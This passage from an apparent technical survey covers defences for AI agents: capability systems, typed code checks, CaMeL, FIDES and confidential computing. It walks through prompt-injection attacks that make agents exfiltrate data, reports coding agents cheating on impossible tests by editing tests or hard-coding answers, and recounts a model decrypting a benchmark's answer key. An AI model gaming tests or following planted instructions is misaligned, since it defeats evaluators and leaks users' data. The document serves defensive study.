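If the agent runs the last two lines and holds neither `seal` nor `unseal`, it can store the box, pass it on or lose it, but can't open it or make a convincing fake. The Spritely Institute's *Sealers*, the documentation for a programming library, describes a third capability that checks whether a box came from the right sealer without opening it. This resembles public-key encryption but uses no cryptography, because the programming language prevents code without `unseal` from opening the box.

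CHERI, a processor design, enforces a similar rule in hardware. An ordinary pointer is just a memory address, but a CHERI pointer is a capability, which also carries metadata whose rules the processor enforces. According to *introducing sealed types* (2025), from the CHERIoT hardware and software project, sealing turns such a pointer into an opaque token that a program can copy and store in memory but can't use. A field in the token records its type, which determines what other capabilities can unseal it. Open Se Cura's programming example, *Sealing opaque types*, adds that any attempt to follow a sealed pointer, or even do arithmetic on it, fails.

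An operating system could seal a handle to an open file, give it to a program, and later get it back with the assurance that nobody had altered it. Because the processor checks the seal, the protection also holds against code in languages that let programs manipulate pointers freely.

### Checking an agent's code before it runs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents that write code. In its system, TACIT, the agent submits short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools one at a time. The compiler checks which capabilities each piece of code could use and rejects code that exceeds its permissions before any of it runs. Odersky and colleagues trust both the compiler and the program that runs the checked code, along with a library of about 1,000 lines and, optionally, a language model on the user's machine. They assume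 the main model, which runs in the cloud, may be cooperating with an attacker.

The compiler does this by recording capabilities in types. A type normally describes what kind of value something is, such as text or a number. Here a function's type also lists the capabilities it can reach. If a function writes to a file `f`, its type includes `f`. A function with an empty list is pure, which means it can calculate a result but can't write a file, contact a server or affect anything else.

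Secret files reach the agent's code in a wrapper called `Classified`. Its `map` operation applies a function to the content and wraps the result, but accepts only pure functions:

```
secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(text => text.length)         // accepted, result stays wrapped
secret.map(text => outbox.write(text))  // rejected by the compiler
```

If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user's terminal shows the content, but the cloud model receives only `Classified(****)`. When a task requires a model to read the secret, such as summarising a confidential incident report, the agent's code can send the wrapped text to the trusted local model, which returns a wrapped answer.

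A file-system capability works only inside the block of code the agent requested it for, and the compiler rejects attempts to store it for later. TACIT can also stop the agent from sending the contents of a permitted file to a permitted server. A sandbox lets this through because it allows both the read and the send.

Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project that contained API keys and other secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. Each model did everything twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them unwrapped. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

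| Model and type of trial | Wrapped | Unwrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 120 injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 120 injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |

We can learn little about the wrapper from the injections, because they succeeded only three times without it, all against MiniMax. The malicious requests are a better test, since without the wrapper Claude leaked secrets in 2 of 11 cases and MiniMax in 8. Anthropic's phishing exercise was also of this type, because the harmful instruction came from the user. With the wrapper, Claude still completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0%, compared with 83.3% and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Claude scored low without the wrapper partly because of their time limits and its habit of stopping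 to warn the user.

TACIT's perfect score against fixed attacks is expected if the compiler works. An attacker would look for a mistake in the compiler or the library, which these trials did not do. On AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection, TACIT blocked all but one injection.

Writing typed code did not make the agents noticeably worse at their tasks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On 300 software repairs from SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, a difference of five repairs. In the customer-service tests, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the code snippets needed another attempt.

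The guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers or information that leaks through timing. It also weakens when the agent starts an outside program, because the compiler can't check what that program does. Machine-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues still had no proof that the restricted version of Scala used for agents provides every guarantee claimed for it. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends the theory to whole kinds of capabilities, with a proof of type safety checked in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same mechanism for programs with gaps that a model fills in, where code in a gap can use only the capabilities available at that point.

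### Turn and its four tests

*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) presents a programming language for agents with a special type for credentials. A program that needs the payment service Stripe requests an identity from the host, the software that runs Turn programs, and receives a handle containing only the name "stripe". The program can't print the handle or convert it to text. When the program passes the handle to a function that makes web requests, the host reads the real token from one of its own environment variables and adds it to the request.

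Kizito supports the claim that credentials stay hidden with four automated tests, all of which Turn passed:

- **Display:** a printed handle reads `<identity stripe>` and does not include the token.
- **Heap:** the memory that holds the program's values contains the provider's name and not the token.
- **Certainty:** Turn does not attach to a handle the confidence score that it attaches to a model's answers.
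- **Independence:** two handles for the same provider share no state.

Only the display and heap tests concern secrecy, and they check that the handle works as designed. None of the four tests involves a language model, a prompt injection or a service that repeats the token in its reply. The host keeps the tokens in environment variables, and Turn's standard library has a module for reading those variables. A program needs a separate identity to use that module, and no test tries to reach a token through it.

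Turn's handles mainly hide the key, although Kizito describes them as object capabilities. A handle identifies a provider and a broad class of access, such as network or files, but doesn't limit the program to particular operations at that provider. A Turn program also gets its handle by giving the host a name, whereas in Miller's model it would have to receive the reference from something that already had it.

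### Can somebody talk the agent into misusing a reference?

Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, so once each kind of output had its own reference, no user could make the compiler mix them up. A language model, however, chooses which reference to use based on text that may come from an attacker. Suppose an agent has one reference to a customer database and another to an outgoing mailbox. A planted instruction could cause the agent to email the records to a stranger, even though both references worked as intended. Miller and colleagues accept that no security model prevents people from writing bad programs, and claim only that capabilities make it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse. An agent that chooses among its references based on whatever it has just read can still be confused.

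Critics have also long objected that anyone who can use a capability can give it away. In 1984 Boebert described an attack on a system with a secret level and a lower level. A program on the lower level saves its permission to write there in a place that a secret program can read. The secret program then uses that permission to copy secrets to the lower level. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only where permissions can travel wherever data can, and most capability systems keep permissions separate from data. A holder also needs an existing connection to a recipient before it can pass on a capability, so an owner can confine an agent by giving it no connection to anyone who should not have the capability.

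Confinement doesn't stop the agent from acting as a go-between. Miller distinguishes permission, which is direct access, from authority, which includes any effect a program can cause through others. If Alice may write to a file and writes whatever Bob asks, Bob has authority over the file without any permission. Similarly, when an agent obeys a malicious web page, whoever wrote the page gains authority over resources the agent can use, without receiving a reference to them. To prevent this, the owner would have to keep the agent from reading untrusted pages or from acting on what it reads, and many useful tasks require both.

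Miller's method of confinement also assumes that the owner starts the program and chooses all its initial connections. He compares it to buying a calculator in a sealed box, where the buyer can see that no wire leads back to the manufacturer. A user has no such assurance with a calculator on the manufacturer's website or a model that runs in somebody else's cloud. TACIT deals with this by keeping the secrets from the cloud model altogether.

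The remaining safeguard is to make each grant small. An agent that can only add entries to one calendar may add false ones, but it can't read the owner's email. Small grants require the owner to know in advance what the task will need, which is easier for a calendar assistant than for an agent that investigates unfamiliar faults.

### A dispute over the word

Miller began to say "object capability", or "ocap", because people used "capability" so loosely that it meant almost nothing. His worst example is POSIX capabilities, a set of fixed flags for programs on Unix-like systems. One of them, CAP_CHOWN, lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine, so it neither identifies a particular file nor limits which files the program can act on.

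The question came up again in May 2025, when Karp started a mailing-list thread called *Capabilities and prompt injection*. The thread was about CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection that tags each piece of data with its source and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities. Miller, responding to a short description, wrote that they "don't even sound vaguely like ocaps" and seemed closer to taint tracking, which follows untrusted or secret data through a program. He thought taint tracking could be very valuable here and said he was not criticising the paper, but he doubted that CaMeL could give the hard guarantees its designers claimed.

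An object capability belongs to a program and determines what that program can do, while a tag belongs to a piece of data and determines where that data may go. Odersky and colleagues regard the two as complementary views of the same problem, since CaMeL follows the data while the program runs and TACIT checks the code before it runs.

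## Can an agent work with data or tests it never sees?

A broker can attach a password to a request without understanding it. Emails and patient records are harder to use without reading them, because a model has to read an email to summarise it, and may then follow instructions planted in it. Several designs therefore split the agent into two models, one that reads the data but cannot act and another that chooses the actions without ever reading the data.

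### A planner and a reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this split in a blog post. A "privileged" model, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools. A "quarantined" model, the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes material between them and stores it under names such as `$VAR1`. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, four things happen:

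1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the reader and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The planner tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The planner sees only the names, so an instruction in the email never reaches the model that could carry it out. Willison allows one exception for answers the controller can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

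Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and doesn't help if somebody tricks the user into pasting in malicious text. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him the budget file. The planner can write the right plan without reading the email, but the reader has to extract the address. An attacker who wrote the email can make the reader return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant will send the budget file there while still following the plan.

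### CaMeL's plan and its checks

Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind closed this gap with CaMeL, which they published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a similar request. The planner first turns the whole request into a program, in a restricted version of Python. For the budget file, the program might be:

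```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", email)
budget  = get_file("budget")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=budget)
```

CaMeL's interpreter, which executes the program, tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value calculated from another inherits its tags. In this example the tags could be:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
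|---|---|---|
| `email` | An outside sender | The user and the sender |
| `address` | The reader's answer, based on `email` | The user and the sender |
| `budget` | The user's own files | The user and the finance team |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Fetching an email is always allowed. A policy for sending files might require that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. If Bob works in finance, the interpreter sends him the budget. If the reader returns an attacker's address, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

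If Bob works elsewhere, the interpreter also has to ask the user to approve his genuine address, because it comes from an untrusted email, just as a forged one would. An attacker could still misdirect the file to a different member of the finance team. DeepMind's researchers list as limitations the need to write and maintain these policies and the risk that tired users will approve everything.

The split can also protect the data. Reading is easier than planning, so a user could rent a powerful planner from a cloud company and run a small reader at home. The cloud company would receive the request but not the emails. TACIT uses its trusted local model in the same way.

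### How much work still gets done?

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these designs, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and plants attackers' instructions in tool results. According to Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), a summary of the DeepMind paper, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and successful attacks fell to zero for most models and environments. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that for the median task with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

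CaMeL completed far fewer tasks in other teams' tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 31.0% of tasks and took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 seconds for the paper's own system. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's failures with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that the planner's program usually retrieved the information and then ended before doing what the user had asked. Ending early also blocks the attack, so a blocked attack doesn't show that the agent can do the task safely.

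All three papers introduce rival defences, whose designers had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. Its performance depends heavily on set-up, because the planner writes code to process results it will never see and so must know their format in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add the format to every tool's description before CaMeL achieved reasonable results. The 77% probably reflects CaMeL's performance with a capable model and well-described tools, and the figures near 30% show what can happen without them.

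CaMeL's policies seem to account for much of its protection and much of the drop in its completion rate. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the model MiMo-v2.5 and no policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the completion rate fell sharply.

### When the next step is in the hidden text

Some tasks defeat a fixed plan however good the planner is. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, nobody can write the program without reading the list. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a precise definition. Let D be the set of all states the data could be in, and S(d) the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data are in state d. A task is data independent if

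⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three latest emails is data independent. Creating a calendar event only if one of them asks for a meeting is data dependent. CaMeL can handle the calendar task by including an "if" in its program, but a to-do list has too many possible contents to prepare for. Data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of those for banking and Slack.

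Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to complete more of these tasks. Its planner chooses one action at a time, and FIDES labels all data, including the planner's context. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

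When a tool returns data that would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner the name. The planner can do three things with it:

- It can pass the variable to another tool unread.
- It can have a reader answer a question about the content, in a fixed form such as yes or no.
- It can open the variable. The context then becomes untrusted, and FIDES refuses consequential actions such as bank transfers.

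Restricting the reader to a fixed set of answers limits what an attacker can send to the planner. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight options carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is too little to hold an instruction. For the calendar task, the planner has the reader check whether any email requests a meeting, and sees the answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader extract the details into a second variable, then passes that variable to the calendar without reading it. A malicious email could still lead to a false appointment.

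Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They left out the fixed answers, which most of the benchmark's tasks don't need. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
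|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the work that the checks had blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the travel score rose to 68%. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

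Costa and colleagues labelled a field in this test as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but no company has such a list of future attacks. They also hid data from the planner only if it was untrusted. In that configuration, FIDES lets the planner read a confidential document from a trusted source, and its policies prevent leaks only by controlling where the agent can send it.

A FIDES planner doesn't know the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and lose the right to act. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, Prudentia, which gives the planner the policies and lets it ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the number of approvals by a factor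 of up to 1.9. However, a user who vouches for an email without noticing a planted instruction has approved everything that follows from it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, treats ways of continuing a blocked task as a separate line of research.

### Agents that give instructions to other agents

The most serious criticism of CaMeL in 2026 concerns systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one from three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. They asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled the planted text as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. The coordinator then included the summary in its message to the third agent, which sends notifications. That agent's planner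 treats whatever the coordinator writes as its user's request, so it read the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one agent and any tool that returns untrusted data, some request will put that data into an agent's instructions. The proof assumes only that users can ask an agent to call any of its tools and pass on the result.

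Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, has agents send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and the receiving planner sees the data only as named variables. They tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two is only about nine attacks in 4,745 trials, so the proof and the constructed example are better evidence of the problem than the averages.

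The test also suggests that hiding data hurts performance less as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two.

All these attack figures come from fixed lists of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a language model keep rewriting its attacks based on which ones succeeded. A filter that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. Some designs that restrict an agent's actions held up much better. Attacks succeeded most often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a text said. Such requests are data dependent, so a fixed plan cannot complete the tasks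 that most need protection.

### Attacks that remain

Data can still be false when it is hidden from the planner. An email can contain instructions that make the model reading it return an empty summary, and no policy will block this, because the agent still sends the summary to the right person. In one such attack, among the few that AgentDojo still counts as successful against several of these designs, the agent quotes a hotel review containing the attacker's text, and the benchmark's scoring checks for that text. *The LLMbda Calculus* traces TACIT's only failure on AgentDojo to the same cause.

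False data can also determine which branch of a plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to prepare for whatever might appear, so its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. One common branch closes cookie notices. The agent clicked on an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice and was taken to an attacker's website, although it never left its plan. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what was there, but attacks got past both checks.

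Policies help little here, because "click at this position" may mean logging in or deleting a file. *SPIDES* (2026) has an operator label the elements of a web page, so that fixed rules can apply to clicks.

A planner can also undermine its own protection by writing a program that is too general. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, the user told CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could carry out any instruction with any tool, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. This happened only with the policy checks off.

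Finally, an agent's actions can reveal data that it never sends. Suppose an assistant books a cardiologist only if a patient's record mentions heart disease. Anyone who sees the booking can infer that the record mentions it. FIDES controls the direct movement of data but not these indirect leaks. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule but rejected it as too restrictive. Roughly, it would have forbidden any publicly visible action after the agent had used a tool that may read secret data.

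### Tests that an agent may run but not read

Programmers check software with tests, short programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. A coding agent that can read its tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem. The owner hides the tests because the agent itself might misuse them, even with no outside attacker.

To measure how often agents cheat, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, whose tests no honest solution can pass. They took tasks from two programming benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to touch the tests, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the 349 software-repair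 tasks in which two tests contradicted each other.

Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it wanted, redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or counted how often a function had run and changed its answer accordingly. Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access on the software-repair tasks:

| Access to the tests | Cheating | Honest performance on the original tasks |
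|---|---|---|
| Read and change | Frequent | The baseline |
| Read only | Lower, especially for models that mainly edited tests | Restored to about the baseline |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

When tests were hidden, most of the few passes seemed to come from agents that had written unusually flexible code to handle unexpected checks. Hiding the tests probably lowered honest performance because tests also describe what the code should do, often in more detail than the specification. Read-only access keeps that information but still lets an agent tailor its code to the tests it has seen. Zhong and colleagues recommend either hiding tests or making them read-only.

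Error messages can also reveal what a hidden test expects. If the test-runner reports that it expected "not prime" for 7, the agent can hard-code that answer. When the tests were visible, letting agents resubmit after such feedback raised honest success from 80% to 83% on average, and cheating from 33% to 38%.

### The encrypted answer key

Encrypting an answer key does not protect it from an agent that can get the decryption key. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it recognised that it was taking a benchmark, worked out which one and decrypted the answers. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the case as *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). The Decoder reports that the model obtained all 1,266 answers and that the decryption key was in publicly accessible code.

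The effect on the model's score was small. In a correction to the model's system card, Anthropic says it found 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent runs. It removed the leaks and reran those problems, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Encryption protects data only from those who cannot get the key. The answers were encrypted when the agent found them, but it could get the key because it had web access. To hide answers from such an agent, an evaluator has to keep the key out of its reach or keep the answers on a separate machine that marks the agent's work and returns only a score.

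## Whom does confidential computing keep out?

A broker hides a password from an agent, and CaMeL hides an email from the model that plans the work, but neither hides them from the host operator. On a rented cloud server, the operator can read memory through the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

Confidential computing keeps out the hypervisor by running the agent or the broker in a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it.

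### From start-up to the release of a key

AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects an entire virtual machine, and Intel's TDX works along similar lines. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to analyse patient records on a rented server. The hospital keeps the records encrypted and will send the decryption key only to a program it has approved. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the mechanisms that make this possible:

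1. When the virtual machine starts, a small separate processor on the chip calculates a hash of its initial contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the contents, and this one is called the measurement.
2. The same small processor generates a random key for this virtual machine. From then on, the chip encrypts the machine's private data whenever it leaves the chip for memory, and decrypts it on the way back.
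3. The virtual machine requests an attestation report, which contains the measurement and the version of the chip's firmware. The small processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD built into the chip.
4. The hospital checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with that of the program it approved.
5. If everything matches, the hospital sends the decryption key.

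In pseudocode, the hospital's side of the exchange might be:

```
nonce  = random()
report = server.attest(nonce)

if  signed_by_genuine_AMD_chip(report)
and report.nonce == nonce
and report.measurement in approved_programs
and report.firmware >= oldest_safe_version:
    send(encrypt(records_key, report.public_key))
```

The nonce, a random number used once, prevents the operator from replaying an old report. The private key that matches `public_key` exists only inside the virtual machine, so the operator can relay the hospital's message but can't decrypt it.

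Encryption alone would not be enough, because the hypervisor still decides which physical memory each address maps to. It could restore an old copy of a page without reading it, perhaps one from before the hospital revoked a user's access. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and where the page belongs. If the hypervisor replaces a page, the virtual machine gets an error instead of the old data.

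The hospital has to trust AMD's chip design, firmware and handling of keys instead of the cloud company's software. Asad and colleagues call this trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. Computing on encrypted data would avoid that dependence on AMD, but Forough and colleagues say it takes 100 to 10,000 times the computing resources of ordinary computation.

### Adding the GPU

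Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. SEV-SNP and TDX protect only the main processor's memory, so an operator could still read the prompts, the answers and the model's weights on an ordinary GPU. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that prevents this.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the virtual machine checks the GPU before using it. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and gets back a signed report. It confirms that the signature traces back to an identity key inside the GPU and that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates. It then compares the measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver with NVIDIA's reference values. The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them. On servers with several of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell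 GPUs, the links between the GPUs are encrypted too.

In ENCLAVEX, a separate service collects the reports from the virtual machine and the GPU. This service runs in its own TEE, which users can check. It then requires a measurement of the AI application before it releases any decryption keys. A model's owner could release weights in the same way.

Schambach and colleagues check the application separately because checking the virtual machine doesn't keep out one insider, the Kubernetes administrator. Many companies use Kubernetes to manage their cloud programs, and its administrators can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. The hardware can't stop this because the administrator's commands run inside the protected virtual machine. ENCLAVEX gives the keys only to the approved application and disables the tools that the administrator could use to copy the application's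 memory.

### Where the protection ends

The hardware protects data only while it is in the TEE. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) points out that memory encryption does not cover what the virtual machine writes to disk, so software has to encrypt that data separately. The same applies to network traffic. Once the hospital has released data to a program that passed the check, it can't recall the data, even if it later learns that the firmware was flawed.

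An agent sends data out of the TEE constantly, since every web search and most tool calls go to somebody else's computer. Forough and colleagues sort the possible attackers into four classes, in order of increasing strength:

| Adversary | What the adversary controls | What confidential computing does |
|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Text that the agent reads | Does not stop the agent from following planted instructions |
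| Compromised co-tenant | Another customer's program on the same hardware | Blocks direct reading of memory, but leaves some leaks through timing and shared hardware |
| Malicious infrastructure operator | The hypervisor, storage and scheduling | Hides memory and detects changes to the code, but can't make the operator keep the machine running |
| Compromised agent | One member of a group of agents | Can prove which software the agent runs, but not that its messages are honest |

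Confidential computing is mainly designed to keep out the infrastructure operator, and it does least against the external attacker, the weakest of the four adversaries. An agent that has read a malicious document can send out whatever data it holds through its answers and tool calls, and the TEE will not stop it. In the 2025 EchoLeak attack, a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose sensitive data without the user doing anything. Running Copilot in a TEE would not have prevented this, because Copilot itself sent the data.

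### Omega

Protecting an agent from both the operator and planted instructions requires a TEE and controls on what the agent can do. Bodea, Misono and colleagues combined the two in Omega, a system built on AMD processors and an NVIDIA H100 GPU (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025).

Omega puts many agents in a single confidential virtual machine, because giving each agent its own would be slow and expensive. In the Omega paper's tests, such a machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 on one server. Omega uses the privilege levels in AMD's SEV-SNP to separate the agents from the software that supervises them. A small monitor has the most privileges. Below it are the orchestrator, which starts the agents, and the programs that control storage, the network and the GPU. The agents and the language model have the fewest privileges, and each agent runs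 in its own sandbox.

The hardware measures the monitor, and the monitor's security module measures the software that loads after it. A user checks these measurements and the GPU's report before sending any data. When an agent finishes a task, Omega adds measurements of the agent's code, the model, the policy, the user's input and the result. The user can then confirm which model and agent produced an answer, and under which policy. Bodea and colleagues verified this protocol with Tamarin, an automated prover, assuming that the hardware's own attestation works.

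Measuring the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega stores these results and reuses them, so later requests mainly need new measurements of the input and output, which take about 0.2 seconds.

Agents in Omega have no direct network access. To use a tool, an agent sends a request to the orchestrator, which checks it against a policy that the agent can't change. This rule lets an agent use a market-data tool and nothing else:

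```
allow_tools :- functionIs("market_data")
```

Policies can also restrict a tool's arguments, limit the number of calls or require the user's approval. For example, if a product page tells a shopping agent that guitars must be bought in pairs, a limit of one purchase prevents the second order. Omega records every request and decision in a log that reveals tampering.

Omega hides credentials from the cloud company, but not necessarily from the agent. In one of Bodea and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to show some API keys stored in a file, and an attacker has planted an instruction to email the file to a stranger. The agent reads the keys, but the policy stops the email because the stranger is not on the list of permitted recipients. This works only if the list is right. If an attacker can receive data through an approved server, as happened with Claude Cowork, the keys can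 still leak. A developer could reduce this risk by running a credential broker in the same confidential virtual machine to hide the keys from both the agent and the operator.

According to Bodea and colleagues, Omega's policies stopped a range of attacks from the benchmark MCPSecBench. Their prototype did not yet include the privilege levels or the measured start-up, so the tests can't show that these parts work. On a benchmark of web tasks, each step took on average 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, which separate programs less strictly. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the missing privilege levels would add at most 0.03%.

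### What does the protection cost?

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel's TDX. The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, and 32 simultaneous requests, each with 1,024 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens. Protection reduced tokens generated per second by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four.

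The cost was much higher in some other configurations. The table includes a test of an older GPU by Schambach and colleagues.

| Hardware | Model and workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 4 B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| 8 B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| 8 B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 1 B200 GPU | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
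| 1 B200 GPU | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software, ten workloads | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| 1 H200 GPU | Llama-3.1-8B, answers of 128 tokens | 35–63% |

Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from communication, since the calculations run at nearly full speed. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. When they ran the model Qwen3.5-9B, each step of generating text required about 185 commands, so the expected delay was about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Software that bundles the commands removes most of this delay. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds a delay that software can't remove. This delay occurs mostly while the model reads the prompt, so it matters less when the answer is long.

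Confidential computing slows training more than it slows answering questions. Training took 11–13% longer for two models of about 40 billion parameters, and 24% longer when one of them was trained with 8-bit numbers to save time.

Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, and they left out start-up and attestation time. Still, they report the unfavourable configurations in detail, and their low overhead figures seem credible for a large model with well-chosen settings. A developer who installs standard software and runs a small model could lose a third of the throughput or more.

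### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat TEEs with cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes WireTap's attack on SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

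| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | DDR4 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | The server | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Theft of the key that signs SGX attestation reports |
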